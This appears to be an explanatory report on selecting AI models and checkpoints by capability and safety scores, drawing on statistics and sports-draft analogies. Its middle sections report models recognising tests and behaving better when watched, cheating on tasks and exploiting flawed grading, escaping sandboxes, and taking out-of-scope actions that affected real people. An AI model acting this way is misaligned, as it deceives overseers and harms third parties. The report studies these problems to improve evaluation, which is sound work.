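| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |

The five most consistent models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 86% when they had to be right on all 16 tries. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grew from 6.6 points on one try to 29.4 points when they had to be right every time.

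GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. If each of its answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get 16 in a row only 70% of the time, but because its errors were concentrated, it did much better. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it sometimes got right. The second kind is probably worse for users, who can learn to avoid a task the model always fails but may trust it with one it failed only once in six tries.

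Ranking the 18 models by single-try score still gives almost the same order as ranking them by consistency, with only two pairs of neighbours changing places. But the single-try score was misleading about how large the differences in consistency were, which matters to a buyer deciding whether the better model is worth a higher price.

These results exaggerate how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had gotten wrong. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the researchers had first removed questions that fewer than three of four people could solve. Individual people got 90.8% of the final starting questions right, less than the best models did on one try. They had scored only 80.3% on the full set, and some of the rise may come from keeping questions that people happened to get right. Nobody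 asked people to answer the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

A model can also do worse in use than its score suggests if it runs on different settings. The figures in the table come from each model's highest tested level of reasoning effort, at which it writes out more reasoning before it answers. At low effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score fell from 80.5% to 63.1%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell from 67.6% to 35.3%. A buyer who chooses a model for its best score and then runs it on a cheaper setting may therefore get less consistent work than the score suggests.

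### A poor test or a narrow range

When scores among leading models barely predict which one does better elsewhere, the test may be poor. It may also be a useful test that predicts little within this group because the models differ too little in what it measures. This is called range restriction, and it can also affect sprint times among drafted players. In AI, the models may instead differ a great deal, but the test has become too easy to show it.

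*Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) reports results for seven models on two versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of work done by typing commands to a computer.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |
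| SWE-1.7 | 81.5% | 7.6% |

Across all seven models, the correlation between scores on the old and new versions is 0.64. Without SWE-1.7, the weakest model, the correlation drops to 0.32. Seven models are too few for a precise figure, but the drop shows how much a correlation can depend on one weak candidate. The top six scored within 5 points of each other on the old version, but their scores on the new one spanned 38 points, so they were not nearly equal. The old version no longer had enough hard problems to separate them, and its top scorer, SWE-2, came fourth on the new one.

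When models get similar scores, a harder test can help show whether the models are similar or the old test was too easy to separate them. If their scores stay close on the harder test, the models are probably similar, but if the scores spread out, the old test had hidden real differences. A harder test might also measure something else, though. Cognition points out that Terminal-Bench 4 describes its tasks in great detail, including how the hidden tests will judge the result. Real users often leave much of what they want unsaid.

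FrontierCode is designed to reproduce that vagueness. For example, a user may report a bug in one place and expect the model to notice the same bug elsewhere. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares eight models on the new version and the previous one. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 10.7 points to 27.8, but 24 of the 28 pairs stayed in the same order. The four pairs that switched order were all at most 3 points apart on the old version.

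The comparison of the two FrontierCode versions is good evidence that wide gaps in score carry over to harder work and that narrow ones may not. It is weaker evidence about usefulness, because Cognition built both versions by the same method and supplied the scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels the older version "Not enough info". Cognition also included its own model, SWE-2, which fell from third place to sixth, so the new version at least didn't favour Cognition's model.

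SWE-2's results also help separate tuning from real improvement. Cognition made it by training an existing model, Kimi K3, further on programming. SWE-2 beat Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one, so the extra training didn't help only on the old tasks. But the differences between models in general were about 2.6 times as large on the new version. If SWE-2's lead had grown as much, it would have been about 15 points.

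METR's maintainers provide the best evidence here that much higher scores go with more useful work, because they judged the work itself. They judged far more fixes acceptable from a model that passed the tests on 51 problems than from one that passed on 30. But the comparison covers only five models, whereas draft researchers have the careers of thousands of players.

Even a large lead may apply only to one kind of work. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in Cognition's coding comparison, 19 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. But on *Humanity's First Exam*, where more than half of the questions involve pictures, Gemini 4 Argon got all 16 answers right 77% of the time, compared with 63% for Claude Opus 5.5. Refusals to answer account for about 4 points of that difference. Most of the rest comes from questions about images and spatial relationships, which are outside the scope of a coding benchmark.

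## What changes when the score measures safety?

A safety evaluation usually counts failures, so a developer choosing by safety looks for the lowest score instead of the highest. The winner's curse still applies, so the checkpoint with the fewest failures will tend to fail more often on new scenarios than it did in the evaluation.

The same error does more harm when the score measures safety. If luck raises a benchmark score from 78% to 80%, the buyer still gets a model almost as good as promised. But a developer will think a model never fails if luck lowers its measured failure rate from 2% to zero. At a million tasks a day, that model will fail about 20,000 times a day.

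### Twenty checkpoints and a clean record

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints that each behave badly in 2% of scenarios, and tests each one on 100 independent scenarios. A checkpoint has a clean record if it never behaves badly in its 100 scenarios.

chance for one checkpoint = 0.98^100 = 0.13

chance for at least one of the 20 = 1 − (1 − 0.13)^20 = 0.94

On average, two or three of the 20 checkpoints will have a clean record. The developer will almost certainly have at least one of these to release, and it will be exactly as unsafe as the others.

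The 94% figure holds only if the checkpoints fail independently. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to fail the same scenarios, which lowers it toward 13%, the chance for a single checkpoint.

If a candidate has no failures in *n* independent scenarios, its true failure rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A candidate with a failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of passing every scenario. This is roughly e^(−*np*), which drops to 5% when *np* reaches 3. After 100 scenarios with no failures, a failure rate above 3% would be surprising.

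The rule holds for a candidate that the developer named before the test, but not for one chosen because its record was clean. Suppose all 20 checkpoints have a true failure rate just above 3%. Each has a little less than a 5% chance of a clean record, so the rule would seldom be wrong about any particular one. But the chance that at least one has a clean record is about 60%, and the rule is wrong about whichever clean one the developer picks. To keep the risk of error at 5%, the developer has to roughly double the bound.

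| Scenarios per checkpoint | At least one of 20 has a clean record (true rate 2%) | Bound for one checkpoint named beforehand | Bound for a clean one picked from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 30% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| 300 | 5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

A clean record is still informative when the checkpoints' true failure rates differ. If half of them fail 2% of the time and half fail 0.2%, the safer kind is about six times as likely to have a clean record, so a checkpoint with one has an 86% chance of being the safer kind. This is shrinkage again, and it still requires knowing roughly how much the candidates vary.

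Real safety tests are often weaker than you would expect from the number of scenarios. If the 100 scenarios are ten situations with ten variants each, and a checkpoint that fails one variant of a situation fails all ten, the developer has only ten independent trials. A checkpoint that fails in 2% of situations then has an 82% chance of a clean record. Graders can also miss failures. If an AI judge misses half of them, a checkpoint that fails 2% of the time appears to fail 1% of the time, and its chance of a clean record over 100 independent scenarios rises from 13% to 37%.

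### A model that recognizes the test

More scenarios and better graders would fix those problems, but not evaluation awareness, which is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. A model may have a low failure rate because it behaves well in general or because it behaves well when it thinks it's being tested, and choosing the lowest rate rewards both.

Suppose checkpoint A behaves badly in 1% of scenarios, both in tests and in real use. Checkpoint B behaves badly in 5% of real tasks, but it recognizes 90% of test scenarios and behaves perfectly in those, so it fails only 0.5% of test scenarios. With 100 scenarios each, luck often decides which one looks safer. A larger test reduces the role of luck but makes the developer more confident in the wrong choice. With 10,000 scenarios, A fails about 100 times and B about 50, so the developer will almost certainly choose B, which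 is five times as likely to misbehave in real use.

Recent results for Anthropic's models could fit either explanation. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a deliberately weakened test environment in 39% of scenarios. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives a figure of 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) reports the same improvement. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

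Anthropic also looked at the model's internal activity during an automated behavioural audit. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) takes these figures from the model's system card and objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can work out how much to adjust the 3.1%.

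The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let people keep track of AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That would be compatible with Anthropic's 43% even if the two tests were the same, because a model can wonder whether it's being tested and then act as it would have anyway.

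The problem appears in models from several companies. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found more verbalized recognition of tests in Meta's Muse Spark than in any model it had seen before, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* acknowledges as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

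The newest models aren't necessarily dangerous. Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees. But a low failure rate is now weaker evidence of low risk than it would be for a model that couldn't tell a test from real work.

### Better training or better guessing

In July 2026, AISI was testing Mythos 5 on cybersecurity tasks, with internet access and without Anthropic's usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. AISI says the most serious of these incidents did no real-world harm.

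AISI then replayed the situation in simulation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the attacks fell because of improved training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Counting attacks can't settle this, since both explanations predict fewer of them.

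Bad conduct in a test the model recognizes is easier to interpret. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

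When a model recognizes a test, a bad result can be much stronger evidence than a good one. Suppose that in tests they recognize, safe models behave well 99.9% of the time and unsafe ones 95%. One good result then multiplies the odds that a model is safe by only 1.05, while one bad result multiplies the odds that it's unsafe by 50. A developer who excuses failures because the model "knew it was a test" discards the most informative results.

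A more direct way to measure the effect is to change what the model believes and see whether it behaves differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that offered a tempting chance to cheat. In some runs, peralice told the model, in an extra line at the start of the instructions, that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The test used Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

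| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 in both conditions, so a developer choosing between them on this score would have picked Fable 5.2 either way. But a developer who saw only the 7% rate would have expected about a fifth as much cheating as occurred without the line. Even the 34% rate comes from an artificial task and may not match real use. peralice stresses that the result is tentative, and it rests on a single task, chosen because it had been the most revealing in earlier work.

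Fable 5.2 also cheated less on a larger set of purpose-built traps, about 10% of the time against about 30% for Opus 5.5. However, it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grading happened to be flawed, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If that's right, much of its improvement is on tasks that a model can recognize as traps.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable situations from real use. During each long task, the model came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use.

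Hsu and Arnesen think the models guessed wrong about what the tests were for. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling it the correct purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate.

When a developer compares checkpoints, this effect matters most if it differs between them, as with any mismatch between score and target. If one checkpoint correctly infers the purpose of a test and another infers the wrong one, the first will look safer even if both would behave identically in deployment.

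### Does sport have a parallel?

Football offers only a loose parallel. Every prospect at the combine knows that teams are testing him and tries his hardest, but a slow player still can't run a fast 40-yard dash, because the drill measures the most he can do. A safety evaluation usually measures what a model tends to do, and a model that recognizes the test can behave completely differently than it otherwise would.

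Interviews and announced drug tests are more like safety tests. A player can present himself in an interview as more disciplined than he is. An athlete who knows the date of a drug test can stop taking a drug in time, so his clean result shows little about the rest of the year. But prospects all know when they are being interviewed, whereas checkpoints may differ in how often they recognize a test, and that difference can change which checkpoint scores highest.

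Teams also have years of film from games the player was trying to win. The nearest equivalent for AI is a record of what a model did in real use, like the one Hsu and Arnesen used for comparison. A developer has such a record for earlier models but not for the checkpoint it is about to release.

### Rejecting a model or training it to pass

A developer whose model fails a safety test can discard it and train another, or keep training the same model until it passes. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues that these two approaches differ in kind, not just in degree.

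Call a model aligned if it reliably acts as its developers intend. MacDermott imagines a laboratory with a list of training ideas, only 10% of which produce an aligned model. It has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. Out of 100 models trained on ideas picked at random, the test would sort them like this:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned (10 models) | 9 | 1 |
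| Misaligned (90 models) | 9 | 81 |

If the laboratory discards every model that fails and tries another idea until one passes, it ends up with a random one of the 18 that pass. Half of those are aligned, so the chance that its model is aligned rises from 10% to 50%. On average, this takes between five and six training runs.

The laboratory could instead penalize the model during training whenever it fails the test. MacDermott assumes that a misaligned model needs only a small change to its weights to pass, and training will tend to produce that change. Nearly every model will then pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned will stay near 10%. He considers this probable but not certain, because it depends on the path that training takes.

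He imagines a person who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker and uses the translation of one sentence as the test. If she stops strangers and asks them to translate it on the spot, the first to succeed probably speaks French. If she instead puts up a poster announcing the prize and the same sentence, the first person to claim it may have looked up the translation. Goodhart's law hardly applies to the questions in the street, but it applies fully to the poster, which gives everyone a reason and a chance to prepare.

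MacDermott accepts that the method does little good when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as other models, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned. Passing seven such tests would multiply the odds by 128 and raise the chance from 1% to 56% if the tests' errors were independent. But a model that recognizes one artificial test may well recognize the other six.

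### How the pressure adds up

When a safety test is used to choose the best of *n* models, the chance of picking one that scores well without being safe is at most *n* times the chance for a single model. Training against the test has no such limit, because thousands of small adjustments can all raise the score without making the model safer.

Real developers fall somewhere in between, as MacDermott acknowledges, because they use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Suppose a laboratory trains 20 variants, keeps the one with the best safety score, trains 20 variants of that one, and continues for ten rounds. The limit grows by a factor of 20 each round, or about ten trillion (20^10) in total. The limit doesn't predict what will happen, but it is now too high to offer any protection. Reusing an ordinary test set raises the same problem.

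The next table starts from MacDermott's example and keeps the share of aligned models at 10%. It assumes that repeated retraining and retesting gradually produce recipes whose misaligned models pass more often.

| Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% |

In the last row the test is useless, even though the laboratory has never trained directly on it. The laboratory could not tell this from the scores, because the pass rate rises just as it would if the models were becoming safer. The test can decline in the same way without any selection if more capable models are better at recognizing it.

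### Objections

A reply to MacDermott, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, accepts the arithmetic but disputes the general rule. It writes the calculation as

odds that a passing model is aligned = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models)

In MacDermott's example, the odds before the test are fixed. Training on the test can improve those odds even as it makes the test less informative. Suppose that rewarding honest answers from early in training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, and that every model then passed. The test would no longer distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones, but the laboratory would have a 60% chance of an aligned model on its first run, compared with 50% after five or six runs.

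This could happen if a model's values settle early and are hard to change later. A weak model can't easily fake good conduct, so rewarding good conduct at that stage might shape what the model actually values. Rewarding it later might only teach a capable model to fake. The reply doesn't claim that training on the test is always better, and it would use some tests in training and keep others in reserve. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also argues that training on imperfect measures of good conduct can help produce it, and takes the fairly good conduct of present models as a hopeful sign. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out.)

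The strength of this objection depends on whether anyone can tell that the odds have improved. A laboratory that has trained on its test can't use the same test to find out. It needs a second test whose errors are largely unrelated to those of the first, and it is hard to establish that they are.

If a training run costs $10 billion, a company may be willing to discard a few failed models but not a hundred. If one model in ten passes the test, the company needs ten runs on average to get one that does. A company that can afford only one run may have to release whatever it gets, so it would care much more about the share of trained models that are aligned than about the quality of the test.

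The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which the reply describes as very unrealistic. The same people think up the ideas, and the runs may differ only in a few settings, so each failure suggests that the remaining ideas are bad too. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy, in which case 20% of ideas produce an aligned model, or hopeless, in which case none do. The average is still 10%, and the test is as accurate as before.

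| Failed models before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 19% |

A pass on the eleventh attempt is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first, even if the two models have identical scores. The reply therefore recommends using a good test on throwaway training runs to learn which training ideas to drop, instead of training models until one passes. A narrower version of MacDermott's main point still holds. If some ideas work and others don't, a test that nobody has trained against can help tell them apart.

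### Safety scores and general capability

A safety score may also mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on dozens of language models. They combined each model's results on ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score, using a statistical method that finds the scale along which the models differ most. They then correlated that score with results on safety benchmarks. Many of the correlations were high, including the one for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. On tests of dangerous knowledge, however, more capable models tended to score as less safe. The paper's title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

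A safety score that correlates strongly with capability adds little information. If the correlation is 0.9, capability accounts for 81% of the variation in the safety score. If chance accounts for another 15%, only 4% can reflect anything specific to safety. A developer would then get nearly the same ranking of checkpoints from the safety score as from a capability benchmark, and most differences between the two rankings would be due to chance.

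The score could still be right, since a model that understands instructions better may cause fewer accidents. But the correlation describes existing models, and it might not hold for a capable model with bad intentions, which would also know the right answers to TruthfulQA.

Evaluation awareness has since added another way for capability to affect a safety score. Recognizing a test and working out its purpose are abilities, and Hsu and Arnesen's models did substantially better when they were told the correct purpose. A stronger checkpoint may work out the purpose on its own, which would raise its safety score even if it behaved no differently in real use. Comparing it with a weaker checkpoint would then partly measure which one is better at guessing the test's purpose.

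## How should a developer or buyer use scores to choose?

A developer should first check whether choosing by score does any better than keeping the last checkpoint of the run. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 75 runs that trained existing models further on worked examples. They split the test questions in half, picked the checkpoint that scored highest on one half, and compared it with the run's last checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint led by 1.33 points on the half used to pick it but by only 0.05 points on the other half, even though the best checkpoint in a typical run scored 3.5 points above the worst.

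Using more questions to choose a checkpoint helps slightly. In 60 of the mathematics runs, choosing with about 310 questions instead of 32 raised accuracy on a separate test by 0.32 points. The checkpoint chosen with the larger set was 0.01 points better than the last one, with a plausible range from 0.33 worse to 0.35 better. Choosing by loss was 0.70 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint. So a laboratory could truthfully report that its selection method beats choosing by loss, even if the method does no better than keeping the last checkpoint.

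These were small runs, and the last checkpoint may be a worse default elsewhere. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that performance fluctuates more during reinforcement learning. The paper's method scores each checkpoint by its rewards on the training problems where it was most uncertain. This worked at least as well as choosing with separate test questions. In either case, a developer can put the last checkpoint on the shortlist and replace it only if another one beats it on fresh questions.

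### Testing in two rounds

A developer with many candidates can get more from a fixed budget by testing them all briefly and then retesting the leaders. For example, suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints and a budget of 10,000 answers. As in the earlier example, the checkpoints average 75%, their true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and they all answer the same questions, so that their errors correlate at 0.8. After each checkpoint answers *n* questions, the error variance that affects the ranking is 375 ÷ *n*.

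1. Give all 20 checkpoints 250 questions, which uses 5,000 answers. The error variance is 1.5, so the reliability is 1 ÷ 2.5, or 0.4.
2. Keep the top five. On average, they are truly about 0.8 points better than the whole group.
3. Give each of the five 1,000 new questions, which uses the other 5,000 answers.
4. Combine each finalist's 1,250 answers and choose the highest score. The error variance is now 0.3 and the reliability 0.77.

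The table compares this plan with other ways to spend the 10,000 answers. The last column is approximate.

| Questions for each of 20 checkpoints | New questions for each of 5 finalists | Winner's true advantage over the average |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | None | 1.4 points |
| 400 | 400 | 1.5 points |
| 250 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 1,600 | 1.5 points |

An even split does best here, but the exact division matters little. A single round would need nearly twice as many answers to get the same 1.6 points. But the two-round plan needs 1,250 different questions instead of 500, and good questions may be harder to get than computing time.

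Retesting also improves the forecast. After a single round, the winner's score would overstate its lead by about 1.1 points. In the two-round plan, the winner's score on the new questions overstates its lead by about 0.4 points, because luck also helps decide which of the five finalists wins. To remove this excess, the developer can test the winner alone on a third set of questions. If that costs too much, the developer should lower its estimate of the winner's lead before forecasting how the winner will perform.

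Tests on real models also favour concentrating questions on the leading candidates. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) searched more than 2,000 fine-tuned versions of four open models, with an average budget of 50 questions per version. Its method kept 100 versions of each model after the first round, and on average it found a version that truly ranked between 2nd and 4th. Giving every version the same number of questions produced choices ranked between 17th and 115th. The difference in accuracy was much smaller, for example 73.6% against 70.5% in the Llama family, because many versions were nearly equal.

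The search found some little-used versions that scored far above the popular ones. One raised the Llama family's score on school mathematics from 83.2% to 96.0%. That gain is too large to be luck, though training aimed at the benchmark could explain part of it. The best version in another family gained only 0.8 points on a broad set of tests, which luck alone could produce when someone picks the best of hundreds of versions.

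A tester can also gradually shift effort toward the leading models. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the next model to test with a probability proportional to 1 ÷ its current rank, so the leader is four times as likely to be chosen as the model in fourth place. In simulations using human ratings from 37 translation contests, this raised agreement with the full ranking from 0.924 to 0.951, on a scale that gives most weight to the top places. However, human raters who see mostly good translations may become stricter as the test goes on.

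When people have to write the correct answers, a developer can also save money by choosing which questions they answer. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) tests a method that picks the most informative questions. Depending on the dataset, the method identified the best model with 15% to 82% fewer answers than the strongest rival method.

### Treating tied candidates as tied

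Sometimes finding the best candidate takes more testing than it's worth. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) calculates that being 95% sure which of 11 language models is best on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, would take at least 15,000 scored answers on average if each model gets its own random questions. Most of that testing goes into separating models that are almost equally good.

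A buyer can instead treat the leading group as tied and choose from it by price or safety. Xu and colleagues urge companies to take account of uncertain rankings, and their method produces such a group. But the models in it aren't necessarily equal. If the range of plausible ranks has to cover 99% of the results, the group on SWE-bench Verified grows to 29 entries, and some are probably worse than the leader.

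It is safer to ask what a difference in quality would be worth. Imagine that model A succeeds on 80% of tasks at $1 per task, and model B on 84% at $5. Model B is worth its price if a failure costs more than

extra price ÷ extra success rate = $4 ÷ 0.04 = $100

The buyer should choose A if a failed task takes up ten minutes of an employee's time, but B may be cheaper overall if a failure means losing a customer. Before using the formula, the buyer should reduce the difference in success rates to allow for luck. If half of B's 4-point lead is probably luck, the break-even cost rises to $200.

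Safety scores can also break a tie in quality, but a small difference between them may be due to chance. For example, chance would often produce a difference as large as two failures in 1,000 scenarios versus four. When a failure could do serious harm, the developer should consider safety even if the candidates aren't tied on quality. The developer can set a maximum failure rate before seeing any results, reject every candidate that exceeds it, and retest the chosen one on new scenarios.

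### What counts as the price

For a model buyer, the closest equivalent to a player's salary is the cost of completing a task. Artificial Analysis (2026) measures this by dividing the total cost of running its Intelligence Index, a combination of several benchmarks, by the number of tasks. The price per token doesn't account for some models using many more tokens than others.

The next table draws on *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), both by Artificial Analysis. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol follows from the report that Gemini 4 Argon cost 2.7 times as much.

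| Test and date | Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents, November | Gemini 4 Neon | 59 | $6.86 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $12.61 |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 58 | $15.47 |
| Intelligence Index, November | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | $6.44 |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | $7.76 |
| Intelligence Index, September | Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | $1.99 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | about $0.74 |

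Among the coding agents, Fable 5.2 cost more than twice as much per task as Neon for nearly the same score. In September, three models scored within one point of each other, but the most expensive cost more than four times as much as the least expensive. Cost differences this large matter much more to most buyers than a point on an index. But a buyer should first check that the models are also close on the buyer's own work, because models with similar overall scores can differ on particular tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that the model took first place on the Intelligence Index in October while leading on only four of the index's nine tests and trailing several models in knowledge work.

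Prices can change while the model stays the same. Argon's $1.99 was a launch discount, and at its full price of $3.98 it would be more expensive than GPT-6 Astra. Published scores can change too. Between late October and mid-November, Opus 5.5's score for coding agents fell from 62 to 58 and Carbon's from 59 to 55, probably because the index changed. So a buyer should compare only scores from the same version of a test.

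Paying for more reasoning doesn't always help either. On one test of visual reasoning, Neon scored 33.4% at its second-highest effort setting and 28.0% at its highest.

A developer choosing between neighbouring checkpoints of one run has already paid for the training, and the checkpoints cost about the same to operate unless one produces longer answers. The remaining costs come mainly from testing and delay. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, puts the cost of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, for about 56 days on 1,024 chips at $2 per chip-hour. After one stage, the team spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. Even if the whole cluster had stood idle for those hours, the delay would have cost about $25,000, or less than 1% of the total.

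A training run costs more, and its cost includes what else the chips could have done. After the release, the Olmo team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips, which comes to about $226,000 at the same rate. When a developer picks one run to continue, a score that overstates how good the run is can lead to an expensive mistake, so a second trial of the leading recipes with new random seeds may be worth the money.

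### When only the best answer counts

The right choice also depends on how the buyer will use the answers. Suppose model A always solves the same half of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while model B has an independent 30% chance of solving any problem on each try.

| What the buyer needs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer on one try | 50% | 30% |
| At least one correct answer in ten tries | 50% | 97% |
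| Ten correct answers in ten tries | 50% | Almost 0% |

An ordinary benchmark would rank A first. But B is much better for a buyer who can recognize a correct answer, for example by running a mathematical proof through a proof checker, because the buyer can discard nine bad attempts and keep the good one. Brill and Wyner similarly argue that a football team might reasonably give up more for a better chance of an elite player. The team can't discard its failures as easily, though, because it has to pay the players who disappoint.

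If nobody can check the answers, B's variety is of little use. If one failure is very costly, as when a model manages a company's payments, the buyer needs to know how often the model succeeds many times in a row.

### Averaging several checkpoints

Instead of choosing a single checkpoint, a developer can combine several into one model by weight averaging, also called merging. If a particular weight is 0.42, 0.48 and 0.45 in three checkpoints, it is 0.45 in the merged model, and every other weight is averaged the same way. Some methods give later checkpoints more influence. The merged model is the same size as each original and takes the same amount of compute to run.

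Averaging helps because training steps keep overshooting the best weights in different directions. This leaves the checkpoints scattered around a good solution, and their average tends to be closer to it. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that averaging works only if the models have a common origin. Two networks trained from different starting points may do the same work with differently arranged parts, so averaging them without first matching up the parts would mix unrelated weights.

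Researchers were averaging checkpoints from a single run by 2018. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues introduced "model soups", which average models fine-tuned from the same starting point with different settings. ByteDance Seed's *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) tested averaging on much larger models. Averaging raised a 100-billion-parameter model's score on the programming test HumanEval from 54.3% to 61.6%, or about 12 more problems out of 164. For a smaller model, averaging 15 checkpoints scored nearly one point higher overall than averaging three. But early in training, averaging checkpoints that were far apart made the model worse.

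Those HumanEval gains came from a stage when the model was still learning in large steps. Developers usually shrink the steps toward the end of training, which also reduces the scatter, and the ByteDance team found that merging gave about the same benefit as shrinking the steps. That may be why Droste and colleagues found no decisive gain from merging late checkpoints of Soofi S. But *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that averaging the last six checkpoints of another language model produced a model consistently stronger than any of the six. Merging takes almost no compute, so a developer can add the merged model to the shortlist and retest it with the rest.

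### Is averaging like trading down?

A football team that trades down gives up one early pick for several later ones. A developer makes a similar trade by dividing one training budget among several shorter runs and merging the results, as Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried in *Trajectory Soup*. They started several runs from the same checkpoint, varying things such as the order of the data. They kept the checkpoints with the lowest loss on validation text from each run and averaged all of those. Averaging checkpoints from a finished run is a looser parallel, because the developer already has them all and gives up nothing.

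Under some simplifying assumptions, their analysis divides the merged model's expected excess loss into three parts:

excess loss = shared error + run error ÷ *N* + fluctuation ÷ (*N* × *K*)

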